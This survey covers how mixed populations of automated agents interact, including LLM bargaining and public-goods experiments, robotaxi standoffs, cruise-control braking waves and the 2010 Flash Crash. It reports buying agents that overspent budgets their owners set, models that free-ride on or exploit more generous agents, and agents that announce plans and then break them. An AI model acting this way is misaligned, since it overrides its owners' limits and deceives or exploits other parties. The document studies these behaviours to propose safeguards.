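In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked whether more capable agents increase the total payoff or take more from weaker ones. They had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games in which the models divided items, bargained over a treaty or chose which shared projects to fund. They measured capability mainly by each model's score on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on pairs of answers.

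As capability rose, the agents jointly achieved more of what was possible, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones. Results shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Choosing a more capable agent therefore did not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off.

Treaty bargaining was more consistently robust to gaps in capability than the other two games. Zhang's undergraduate thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), suggests that this robustness is limited. It measured exploitation against fairness standards such as the Nash bargaining solution and found the clearest signs of exploitation in item division and in diplomatic accords, apparently the same game as treaty bargaining.

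*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining, and that under strong competition, more capable models did not always get better results. An owner who pays for a better model may therefore gain little from it in the most competitive markets.

### Groups that share a resource

An agent can also gain by leaving the work to others. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a *public goods game* for four players. In each round, every player receives 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, including those who kept their points:

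| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

A player earns 50 more points in that round by keeping its own points, whatever the others do. But if every player keeps its points, each ends with half of what it would have had under full cooperation.

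Li and Shirado formed groups from GPT-4o and o1, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). In a single round, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. The groups then played ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but in groups with two of each, the contribution rate still ended below 50%.

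Groups of four o1 agents earned 740 points on average, less than any mixed group, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. These figures match a group's gain over ten rounds beyond the points it received, and that gain cannot exceed 4,000. The more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned. The low total therefore reflects a defect in the newer model, which a test with only o1 agents would have revealed. The unequal division occurred only when both models were present, because four o1 agents had no generous agent to take advantage of.

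*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and mostly avoided the group with punishments. It earned 39.8 tokens per round, just under the 40 that an agent gets when nobody contributes. Each game also used copies of a single model, so the results confirm that some reasoning models cooperate badly among themselves but do not show what happens when such a model meets a more generous one.

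### Cooperation among newer models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and test results for later models are less consistent. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six group games. Larger models came closer to the best result for the group, and reasoning versions did no worse on average than others.

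*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing information, and found no clear relation between capability and cooperation. o3 still withheld information and reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) proposes that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated rules of the game reward. If so, the same model could be selfish in one market and cooperative in another with different rules.

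*OpenSocialJax* (2026) put newer models in simulated teams that had to keep a river clean so that apples would grow. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning in a team of different models, and it kept cleaning even after recording that one teammate never did. This mixed team collected more apples than any team built from a single model, except a team of Claude agents. But Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

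Claude, the agent that lost out, was hardly weak, since it was the most successful of these models when every agent on the team ran the same model. Whether the others exploited it depends on what its owner wanted. The result was good for an owner who cared mainly about the river, but an owner who wanted as many apples as possible had an agent whose work regularly benefited its rivals.

In a second game, the agents shared an orchard that ran out if they picked too fast. A team of only Claude agents made it last much longer than teams made up of a single other model. The mixed team used it up as quickly as those other teams did, so overpicking by the other models is enough to explain the mixed team's failure.

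*When Agents Lie* (2026) gives a clearer case of exploitation. Agents announced their plans and then chose whether to follow them. A single Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama trusted the announcements, and the others did not. When Llama could use more of the announcements, it earned even less. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned 2.00 points, the same as they did, because all of them acted selfishly and expected the others to do so too. The gap in the first group therefore came from Llama's trust in a mixed group, though its size depended on the game.

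*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in repeated games, Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round, while GPT-5.2 reliably stopped. An agent that could identify Claude 4.6 could exploit this by cooperating until the last round, then defecting for the larger payoff.

### Hidden disadvantage as a safety problem

When an agent negotiates badly, its losses can be a safety problem as well as unfair, because they are hard to notice. People control automated agents by watching for harm, then correcting, restricting or replacing the agent that caused it. They are unlikely to notice a bad deal if the goods arrive and the price looks plausible. The agent then repeats its mistake in later deals, and other agents can learn to expect it. Overpaying by $2 for a second-hand book is unfair at most, but if hospitals use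 such agents to buy medicines, or drone operators use them to bargain for airspace, the losses could include supplies and safety margins.

Project Deal supports the first part of this argument, since its participants rated good and bad deals as equally fair. The last part is still a prediction, because the bargaining experiments involved only money, ordinary goods or points. Even so, the buying agents that went over budget failed in a way that matters for safety, because they spent money their owners had told them not to spend.

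Small losses are hard to detect even for an owner who looks for them. Suppose prices for comparable goods vary around the going rate with a standard deviation of $10, and an agent overpays by $2.45 on average. The owner would need about 67 purchases before the average loss was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The owner would also have to know the going rate. A company that makes thousands of purchases could run this check, but a household probably could not.

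Some owners will switch to a better agent, but they need a reason to, and 11 of the 28 people in Project Deal who had tried both Haiku and the stronger Opus preferred Haiku's results. Switching also helps less as more people do it. Project Deal's estimates imply that if a buyer and seller both moved from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only 23 cents, while both would pay for a more expensive model. Owners may do no better by bargaining in person. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students.

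Another objection is that everyone benefits when agents find better deals. Liang and Xu's results partly support this, because the flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible gain and the oldest models 91.0%. But the flagships took longer to agree. With losses from delay included, both groups achieved about 65%.

A larger total benefit can also leave some participants worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 15 AI agents and 5 people chose between two roads. The mixed group did better overall than an all-agent group, but the agents' travel time averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but only if someone measured the losses and arranged the payments.

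A seller might also object, fairly, that its agent is supposed to get a good price. In traffic, a car that brakes more gently to protect an older one may lose little, because both owners want to avoid a crash. But a selling agent that lowers its price to spare a weak buyer gives away its owner's money. It is therefore more reasonable to expect protection from the weaker agent's developer and the market's operator, though the stronger agent can still be expected not to lie.

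### Protecting the weaker side

The simplest protection is to take the final decision away from the language model. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) recommends enforcing price caps outside the model, keeping logs that others can check and having people oversee important deals. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before weaker models can agree to a contract. These checks would stop a buying agent from exceeding its budget and a selling agent from accepting less than cost, but a buyer with a $100 limit could still pay $90 for something that a better agent would have got for $70.

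Changing how the market sets prices could address that problem. In a *Vickrey auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a buyer does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, and skill at haggling doesn't help. The models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* came close to bidding this way, even though they differed greatly in how they cooperated. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that auctions and similar rules should decide which agent gets a resource that several want. Auctions work less well when only one buyer is interested, as is often the case with used goods.

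More complicated protections can be too hard for weak agents to use. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, including binding contracts. In one game where the players do best by cooperating, contracts were the only method that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen-30B to cooperate.

A single agent could also act for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one shared agent with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In a personal-assistant task, the shared agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. But a buyer and a seller would both have to trust a shared agent with their price limits, and either could lose if it favoured the other.

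A marketplace could use its records to show owners what their agents paid for common goods and what other agents paid for the same goods. This would reveal a disadvantage without changing how anyone bargains. An owner whose agent kept paying 12% more than others would then have a reason to replace it.

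## Automated vehicles that meet on the road

Two robotaxis that meet on a narrow street have compatible goals, since each needs to get past the other. They can still end up in *deadlock*, where each vehicle waits for the other or presses forward against it, and neither vehicle's rules resolve the conflict.

### How driving rules produce a deadlock

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street with room for only one, so that one of them has to reverse into a gap between parked cars. One company programs its cars so that whichever is nearer to a gap reverses. A rival's cars go by the slope, and the one facing downhill reverses. Each rule works between cars that share it, because exactly one of the two reverses. When the two companies' cars meet, there are four possibilities:

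| First company's car | Rival's car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nearer to a gap | faces uphill | the first reverses |
| farther from a gap | faces downhill | the rival reverses |
| nearer to a gap | faces downhill | both reverse |
| farther from a gap | faces uphill | neither reverses |

If all four are equally common, neither car reverses in a quarter of the meetings. This deadlock is due to the mixture.

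Identical cars deadlock for a different reason. Two copies of one program that face mirror images of the same street make the same choice, unless their rule singles out one of them. If the rule is to wait until the other car moves, both wait forever. They can break the tie by choosing at random. If each car reverses with a probability of one-half at each attempt, exactly one of them reverses half the time, so the pair needs two attempts on average. A car that chooses this way also needs two attempts on average when it meets a car that never reverses. But a car can't use this method if another vehicle is right behind it.

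### Two standoffs in Austin

The October 2026 standoff happened on an Austin street with parked cars along both sides. According to 快科技, the video shows a Waymo Jaguar and a box-shaped Zoox vehicle head-on, with a Tesla Cybercab also caught in the jam. The person filming said that the Waymo kept creeping forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab tried to reverse to make room. The vehicles moved back and forth several times without clearing the street.

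快科技 infers that the problem in the video is structural, because each company's software works alone and cannot negotiate with the others over who goes first. That may be right, but the Waymo may instead have failed to recognise the Cybercab's reversing as an offer to let it through, or the space may have been too small. Herger, who also wrote about the video, adds that robotaxis had already had two-way "duels". Neither account quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla, and only the companies' logs could show what each car was waiting for.

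Austin was the only city where all three companies ran driverless services, according to 快科技, and the Cybercab had been open to the public there only since September 4. The City of Austin also lists Volkswagen's ADMT, Avride and Motional as testing or mapping. Including them raises the number of different company pairings to test from three to 15.

The evidence for the November case, in which a Cybercab got caught between two Waymos, consists of two photographs and a passenger's account. The photographs, which Alvarez reproduces, show where the cars stood but not how they got there. Only the passenger, Chase Dowling, reported the wrong-lane turn. If the road behind either Waymo was clear, that car could have ended the standoff by reversing, without any contact between Waymo and Tesla.

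A near miss in Austin in February 2026 also began with a Waymo's turn. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video in which a Waymo turns onto a road and apparently crosses the yellow centre lines towards a driverless Tesla. An influencer riding in the Tesla said the car had detected the Waymo early and swerved. If so, one agent compensated for another's error, although the video does not establish that the cars would otherwise have collided. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

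### Standoffs between identical cars

Waymo's cars have blocked one another much as the three makes did in Austin. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two Waymos repeatedly trying to edge past each other in a street wide enough for only one car. The person who posted the clip called it "10 minutes of amusement".

On December 6, 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of them appeared to have hit each other and that the third, coming the other way, had stopped. In a statement quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, Waymo confirmed that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. Its staff drove them back to the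 depot manually.

Larger groups of identical cars have jammed too. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes about 20 cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, crawling with their hazard lights on. Some had turned around and were facing the others. Cruise attributed the jam to heavy pedestrian and vehicle traffic.

Two vehicles of the same make can therefore end up in a standoff, but a difference between makes may still make one more likely. If two Waymos got stuck in one of every 1,000 meetings on a narrow street, and a Waymo and a Zoox in one of every 100, people would film both kinds of standoff. Nobody has published how often each kind of pair meets and passes without trouble, so the videos are not enough to tell whether mixed pairs get stuck more often.

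Some failures spread through a fleet because the cars are alike. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. Every car applied the same rule, so each new arrival joined the queue.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

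Waymo had trained its cars to call for remote guidance at broken traffic lights. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the calls quickly overwhelmed the operators. The rule works well when one light fails. But if 50 operators each needed a minute per call, 1,500 simultaneous calls would take half an hour to clear, and a car might have to call again at the next dark junction. A Waymo attorney said the company had learned that cars sometimes need to go ahead without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop. If the cars had belonged to several companies with different rules, some would probably have kept moving, but they would still have had to get around the stalled ones.

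### Crashes between robotaxis

Waymo has also reported to NHTSA, the US regulator, collisions between its own cars. In two Arizona crashes in the summer of 2025, the driving systems of both cars were in control, and Waymo reported no injuries.

The first crash happened in Mesa in June. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-11224* (2025), a passenger got into a Waymo and, just after it set off, opened the front door and got out, so the car stopped. The passenger got back in, and the car began to pass a stationary Waymo. While it was passing at about 6 mph, the passenger opened the door again and hit the other car's mirror. The same thing could have happened beside a parked delivery van, so this crash is not evidence about how automated cars interact.

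The second crash did depend on what both cars were doing. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11424* (2025) describes two Waymos leaving neighbouring parking spaces in Phoenix in July. One reversed out and stopped before turning forward and to the left. While it was stopped, the car from the space on its left began to reverse. The first car then moved forward and hit the side of the second at about 5 mph. Each car had moved into space that the other needed, a mistake that human drivers also make in car parks.

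The Phoenix record gives the reporting car's driving system as fifth generation, version 10. It lists the other car only as an "SUV". The two cars probably ran the same system, but the record does not confirm it.

This gap also makes crashes between different companies' cars hard to find. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* indexes 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers, filed under the NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Many such reports don't give the other vehicle's make. In NHTSA's *Report 30610-15638* (2026), for example, Zoox describes the vehicle that rear-ended its test car in Las Vegas as a "passenger car (Vehicle 2)". A person may have been driving it, or a driver-assistance system may have been on.

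The records include a code that links reports of the same crash, so a researcher could look for crashes that two companies reported. This search would miss any crash that only one company reported. NHTSA also warns that companies can give different information about the same crash, and that they sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports.

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how often the cars met. Suppose a city has 250 robotaxis from one company and 100 from another, and any two are equally likely to meet. About 41% of all possible pairs contain one car from each company. If mixing made no difference, about 41% of the crashes between robotaxis would involve both companies, and only a clearly higher share would suggest that mixing mattered. The number of meetings also grows faster than the fleets, since doubling both fleets would create about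 four times as many possible pairs. Tesla's registered robotaxis in Texas passed 1,000 in late October 2026, according to Alvarez.

Crash data do not normally include standoffs and near misses. Cities keep other records, but these depend on who reports incidents. Austin's data cover only incidents that residents or city departments reported directly to the city, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

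### Old and new hardware in one fleet

One company's fleet can be a mixed population too. Tesla's cars with the older HW3 computer get a more limited version of the driving software than cars with its successor, AI4. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk blamed HW3's low memory bandwidth on a fault in a chip component that another company had designed. Tesla cannot fix a chip fault with a software update and can only fit the software to what the chip can do, so the two groups of cars are likely to keep driving differently.

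Both Tesla computers work from cameras. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) reports that Waymo and others use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla uses neither. Cars from two companies can therefore differ more than two generations of car from one company.

Waymo's fifth-generation system drives its Jaguars, and its sixth drives a van-like vehicle called the Ojai. When Waymo announced the sixth generation in 2024, it listed 13 cameras and four lidars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars on the fifth. The two generations do not detect exactly the same things, though the newer system is not necessarily weaker, since each of its sensors may be better.

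Regulators have begun to treat a generation of an automated driving system as a separate product. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's resulting investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers the fifth-generation system and an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

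There seems to be no public comparison of safety between generations of either company's cars. Alvarez cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, but that figure combines all of Waymo's cars. Outsiders can count fifth-generation crashes in NHTSA's records, but to turn the counts into rates, they would need to know how many miles each generation had driven and on what kinds of road. These rates would still mostly reflect encounters with human drivers. To find out whether old and new Waymos have trouble with each other, Waymo would have to record the generation of both cars each time two of them meet.

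### Braking that grows along a line of cars

Far more cars have *adaptive cruise control*, which brakes and accelerates automatically to keep a set distance from the car ahead while a person steers. Even when every car in a line keeps a safe distance, a slight slowdown at the front can grow into hard braking at the back.

If two cars travel at 30 m/s and the second keeps a one-second gap, they are 30 m apart. The first suddenly slows to 28 m/s. The second takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then matches the new speed. By then the gap has shrunk by 2 × 1.5 = 3 m, to 27 m. At 28 m/s, a one-second gap is 28 m, so the second car has to make up 1 m. It does this by dropping to 27 m/s for a second, so a third car behind it must respond to a slowdown of 3 m/s instead of 2.

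A longer gap of two seconds keeps the second car from having to slow below 28 m/s, because the distance it must keep falls from 60 m to 56 m while the actual gap falls only to 57 m. However, fewer cars fit on the road when gaps are longer. Messages from cars farther ahead could also help by letting a car respond sooner.

A line of cars is *string stable* if slowdowns shrink as they pass from car to car, and *string unstable* if some of them grow. *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven car models from two makes, all of the 2018 model year. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which a car with its adaptive cruise control on followed another car. They then fitted a mathematical model of how each system responds and found that all seven were string unstable. Newer systems may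 do better.

Each car in the line multiplies the slowdown by some factor. If car $i$ multiplies it by $g_i$, a slowdown of $\Delta v$ at the front becomes

$$\Delta v_n = g_1\, g_2 \cdots g_n\, \Delta v$$

by the $n$th car behind. The factor depends on how long the slowdown lasts, so a system can amplify quick changes and smooth out slow ones. Take a slowdown of 2 m/s, old cars with a factor of 1.15 and new cars with a factor of 0.8:

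| Ten following cars | Slowdown of the last car |
|---|---|
| all old | 8.1 m/s |
| five old, five new | 1.3 m/s |
| all new | 0.2 m/s |

The mixed line does better than the all-old one. This holds whenever each car responds only to the one ahead and in proportion to that car's slowdown, because multiplying the factors together then always gives a result between those of the two uniform lines. In this model, the old cars cause the amplified braking, and every better car that joins the line reduces it.

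The model no longer applies when cars brake as hard as they can, because their responses are no longer proportional. In a line of cars with unstable systems, a small disturbance can grow until cars reach that limit. Differences between the cars' brakes then matter again, as when an old car follows a new one with better brakes.

### Testing with several live driving systems

Developers commonly test driving software in simulation, against other cars that follow a fixed path or a simple rule. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision that such tests can miss. A driving system avoids a scripted car, but when the researchers replace that car with a second live system that has the same start and destination, the two systems collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

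An earlier method, DoppelTest, by Huai and colleagues, had already put several live systems into one simulation. It searches for situations in which they crash or break traffic rules, which can lead it to find the same problem repeatedly. The method of Cavaleri and colleagues, EVITA, searches for variety in how the cars affect one another:

1. It creates ten random scenarios, each with at least two cars. A scenario sets where the cars start, where they are going and, in town, when the traffic lights change.
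2. It runs each scenario and counts the *interactions*. An interaction is a moment when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a red light, probably explains the change.
3. It scores a scenario higher for having many interactions, for having kinds that earlier scenarios lacked, and for using few cars.
4. It combines and alters the best scenarios to make new ones, and repeats the process until time runs out.

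Cavaleri and colleagues tried both methods on two open-source systems. They ran Apollo, an industrial driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on a simulated copy of streets in Sunnyvale, California, and FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, on five stretches of motorway and suburban road.

With Apollo, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest produced 30 collisions of four kinds. The researchers counted two collisions as the same kind if the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle all fell in the same ranges. The two methods caused about the same number of interactions between cars, so more interaction does not explain EVITA's higher counts. EVITA also found more cases of speeding and of cars mishandling traffic lights. With FrenetiX, EVITA found more kinds of collision on all five roads and more collisions in total on four.

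Most of the collisions happened at shallow angles and at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h, typically when one car failed to overtake another. EVITA usually needed only two to four cars in the FrenetiX tests, while most of DoppelTest's scenarios had five to eight. A developer can trace the cause of a crash more easily when fewer cars are involved.

One software fault could cause several of the 14 kinds of collision, which means there may be fewer than 14 defects. The experiments compare EVITA with another method that uses live systems, so they do not measure how many of the 53 collisions a test with scripted traffic would have missed.

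All the cars in each test ran the same system, either Apollo or FrenetiX. The failures therefore occurred among cars of the same kind, as did the contact between two Waymos in Phoenix. Cavaleri and colleagues present their work as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers together, which they have not yet done.

A researcher could test the effect of mixing by running the same scenario with two copies of Apollo, with two copies of FrenetiX, and with one of each. EVITA can already describe scenarios for both systems in one format, but each system still runs in its own simulator. Apollo and FrenetiX are publicly available, but a test of the cars that met in Austin would also require Waymo, Zoox and Tesla to each supply their driving system, or at least a program that behaves like it.

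## Fast and slow trading programs

In a line of cars, a slight slowdown can grow because each car reacts to the one ahead. Trading programs, most of which follow fixed rules, also react to one another, often within microseconds. Exchanges record the programs' messages, so researchers can reconstruct failures in much more detail than they can a standoff between robotaxis.

An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell. Some orders trade at once at the best price available, while others name a price and wait in the *order book*, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. A *quote* is a waiting offer that others can accept. A *market maker* posts quotes to buy slightly below the going price and sell slightly above it, and earns the difference.

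### Trading against an old price

Suppose a market maker's program offers to buy shares at £9.99 and sell them at £10.01. Public news then raises the fair price to £10.05. Anyone can still buy at £10.01 until the program withdraws its quote. A faster program buys 1,000 shares and gains 4p on each, or £40, which the market maker loses. Traders call this *sniping*.

Sniping is exploitation, not just faster competition, because the old price is a predictable error. Other investors also bear part of the cost. If the market maker trades 10,000 shares with ordinary customers for each time it is sniped, it earns £100 from those trades and loses £40 to the sniper. To recover the £40, it has to charge those customers another 0.4p a share.

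In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found a pattern that fits sniping in US futures trading in May 2010. The fastest accounts normally did 34% of the buying that accepted a waiting offer. They did 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% in the first 100 afterwards.

Making every program equally fast would not end sniping, because differences in speed mainly decide who loses. Suppose five firms have equally fast programs, and one firm has posted a quote that news then makes outdated. That firm's program sends a cancellation, and the other four send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and the cancellation arrives first only one time in five, so the quote is sniped the other four times.

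### Races on the London exchange

Ordinary order book records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so a race between traders looks like a single purchase. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages to and from the exchange, which include the failed attempts. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the data as 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

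According to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so most races were between fast programs.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows). Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They also estimate that races cost around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, and that ending them would make trading 17% cheaper. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because the data come from one exchange in 2015.

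### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Shares in Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

The official account is a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the passages that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

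This was a weaker agent than the fast traders' programs because it took no account of price. In the regulators' account, the two kinds of program formed a loop:

1. The selling program measured the last minute's volume and sold 9% of that amount.
2. Fast traders bought many of the contracts. They kept their holdings small, so they soon sold again.
3. With few slower buyers left, other fast traders bought the same contracts and passed them on in turn.
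4. Each resale added to the volume, although no new long-term buyer had appeared.
5. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling more, while the price fell.

A simple model shows how strong this loop can be. Let other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and let each contract from the selling program change hands $k$ times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells $S_t$ contracts in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

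$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(10{,}000 + k S_t)$$

| Times each contract changes hands | First minute | Second minute | Third minute | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | no limit |

Sales keep growing if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, and level off otherwise. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

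By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading in it for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

On the regulators' account, the crash came from the combination of the selling program and the fast traders. If the buyers had been slower and kept what they bought, each contract would have changed hands once and the program's sales would have stayed below 1,000 a minute in the model. If the seller had stopped when the price fell too far, the fast traders would have had no more contracts to pass among themselves.

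### Other accounts of the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to 6, covering over 15,000 accounts. They classified the 16 most active accounts that kept small positions as high-frequency traders. From May 3 to 5, these accounts' holdings moved with prices in a regular pattern. This pattern did not change significantly as prices fell on May 6, but the pattern for slower market makers did.

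The loop can occur without unusual behaviour from fast traders, so this finding is compatible with it. Tests on ordinary days would also have missed the danger. High-frequency traders did 29% of the day's trading, or more than a million contracts, but never held more than about 4,000 at once, as one would expect if they passed contracts on quickly.

But the same records suggest that the size of the sell-off may have mattered more than the difference in speed. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Slower market makers together never held more than 1,500 contracts, so the market might also have crashed if they had been the only market makers.

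CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, objected to blaming the selling program. It stated that the fund made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of its own sales while prices were rising. This would make the mixture of that program and fast traders a minor factor. But the first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rapidly growing feedback loop could also produce a small share. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes only 4.5% of current sales when volume doubles. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

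Another explanation for the crash is deception. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, used a program that placed large sell orders a few price steps above the market and kept moving them so they would not trade. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called *spoofing*, and here it makes supply look larger than it is. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

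The 2010 investigators had the whole order book but did not look for spoofing, according to James Moser, who was then the CFTC's acting chief economist (Treasury & Risk, 2015).

Aldrich and colleagues analyzed the order book millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Orders as far from the market price as his had little or no effect on later prices, and he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., about two minutes before the steepest fall began. However, Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some programs treated distant orders as a warning and stopped buying. Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book as a sign of real supply. If spoofing did cause the crash, the fault lay in how those programs interpreted the book, and a market made up entirely of them would have been easier to deceive.

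Aldrich and colleagues find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. In their simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who accept others' quotes to slower investors who trade on what a share is worth. So the same fast programs could be safe in one market and dangerous in another that has too few slower investors.

INSEAD Knowledge gives another account, in which the links between markets failed. Just before the crash, prices for the same shares drifted apart on different exchanges, and the shares that did so first were the first to crash. Traders who normally buy a share where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive had apparently withdrawn, which left each seller with only the buyers on one exchange. In this account, the crash had more to do with how trading was split between exchanges than with which programs interacted.

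### Pauses, price bands and batch auctions

The easiest fix for the loop would have been a price limit in the selling program. An exchange can't count on every owner to set one, so it needs protections of its own.

During a *trading pause*, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange fills none of them until it reopens with an auction. Five seconds is too short for most people to act, but long enough for slower programs to send new buy orders. CME Group credits its pause with the recovery in 2010. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later, and prices recovered just after the reporting system began to label them as late. The pause may have helped, or traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current.

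Pausing one market also leaves prices in the others free to fall. Individual shares kept falling after trading in the E-mini paused, which is one reason CME Group asked for the same price limits across all share markets and the futures based on them.

A *price band* blocks trades too far from a recent price. With a band of 5% around $40, nobody could sell a share for less than $38. The US rule for individual shares, Limit Up-Limit Down, combines a band with a pause. Bands prevent absurd prices but do not bring back buyers, and a crash can still continue in steps if the band follows recent prices down. A tight band also delays trading when bad news is real.

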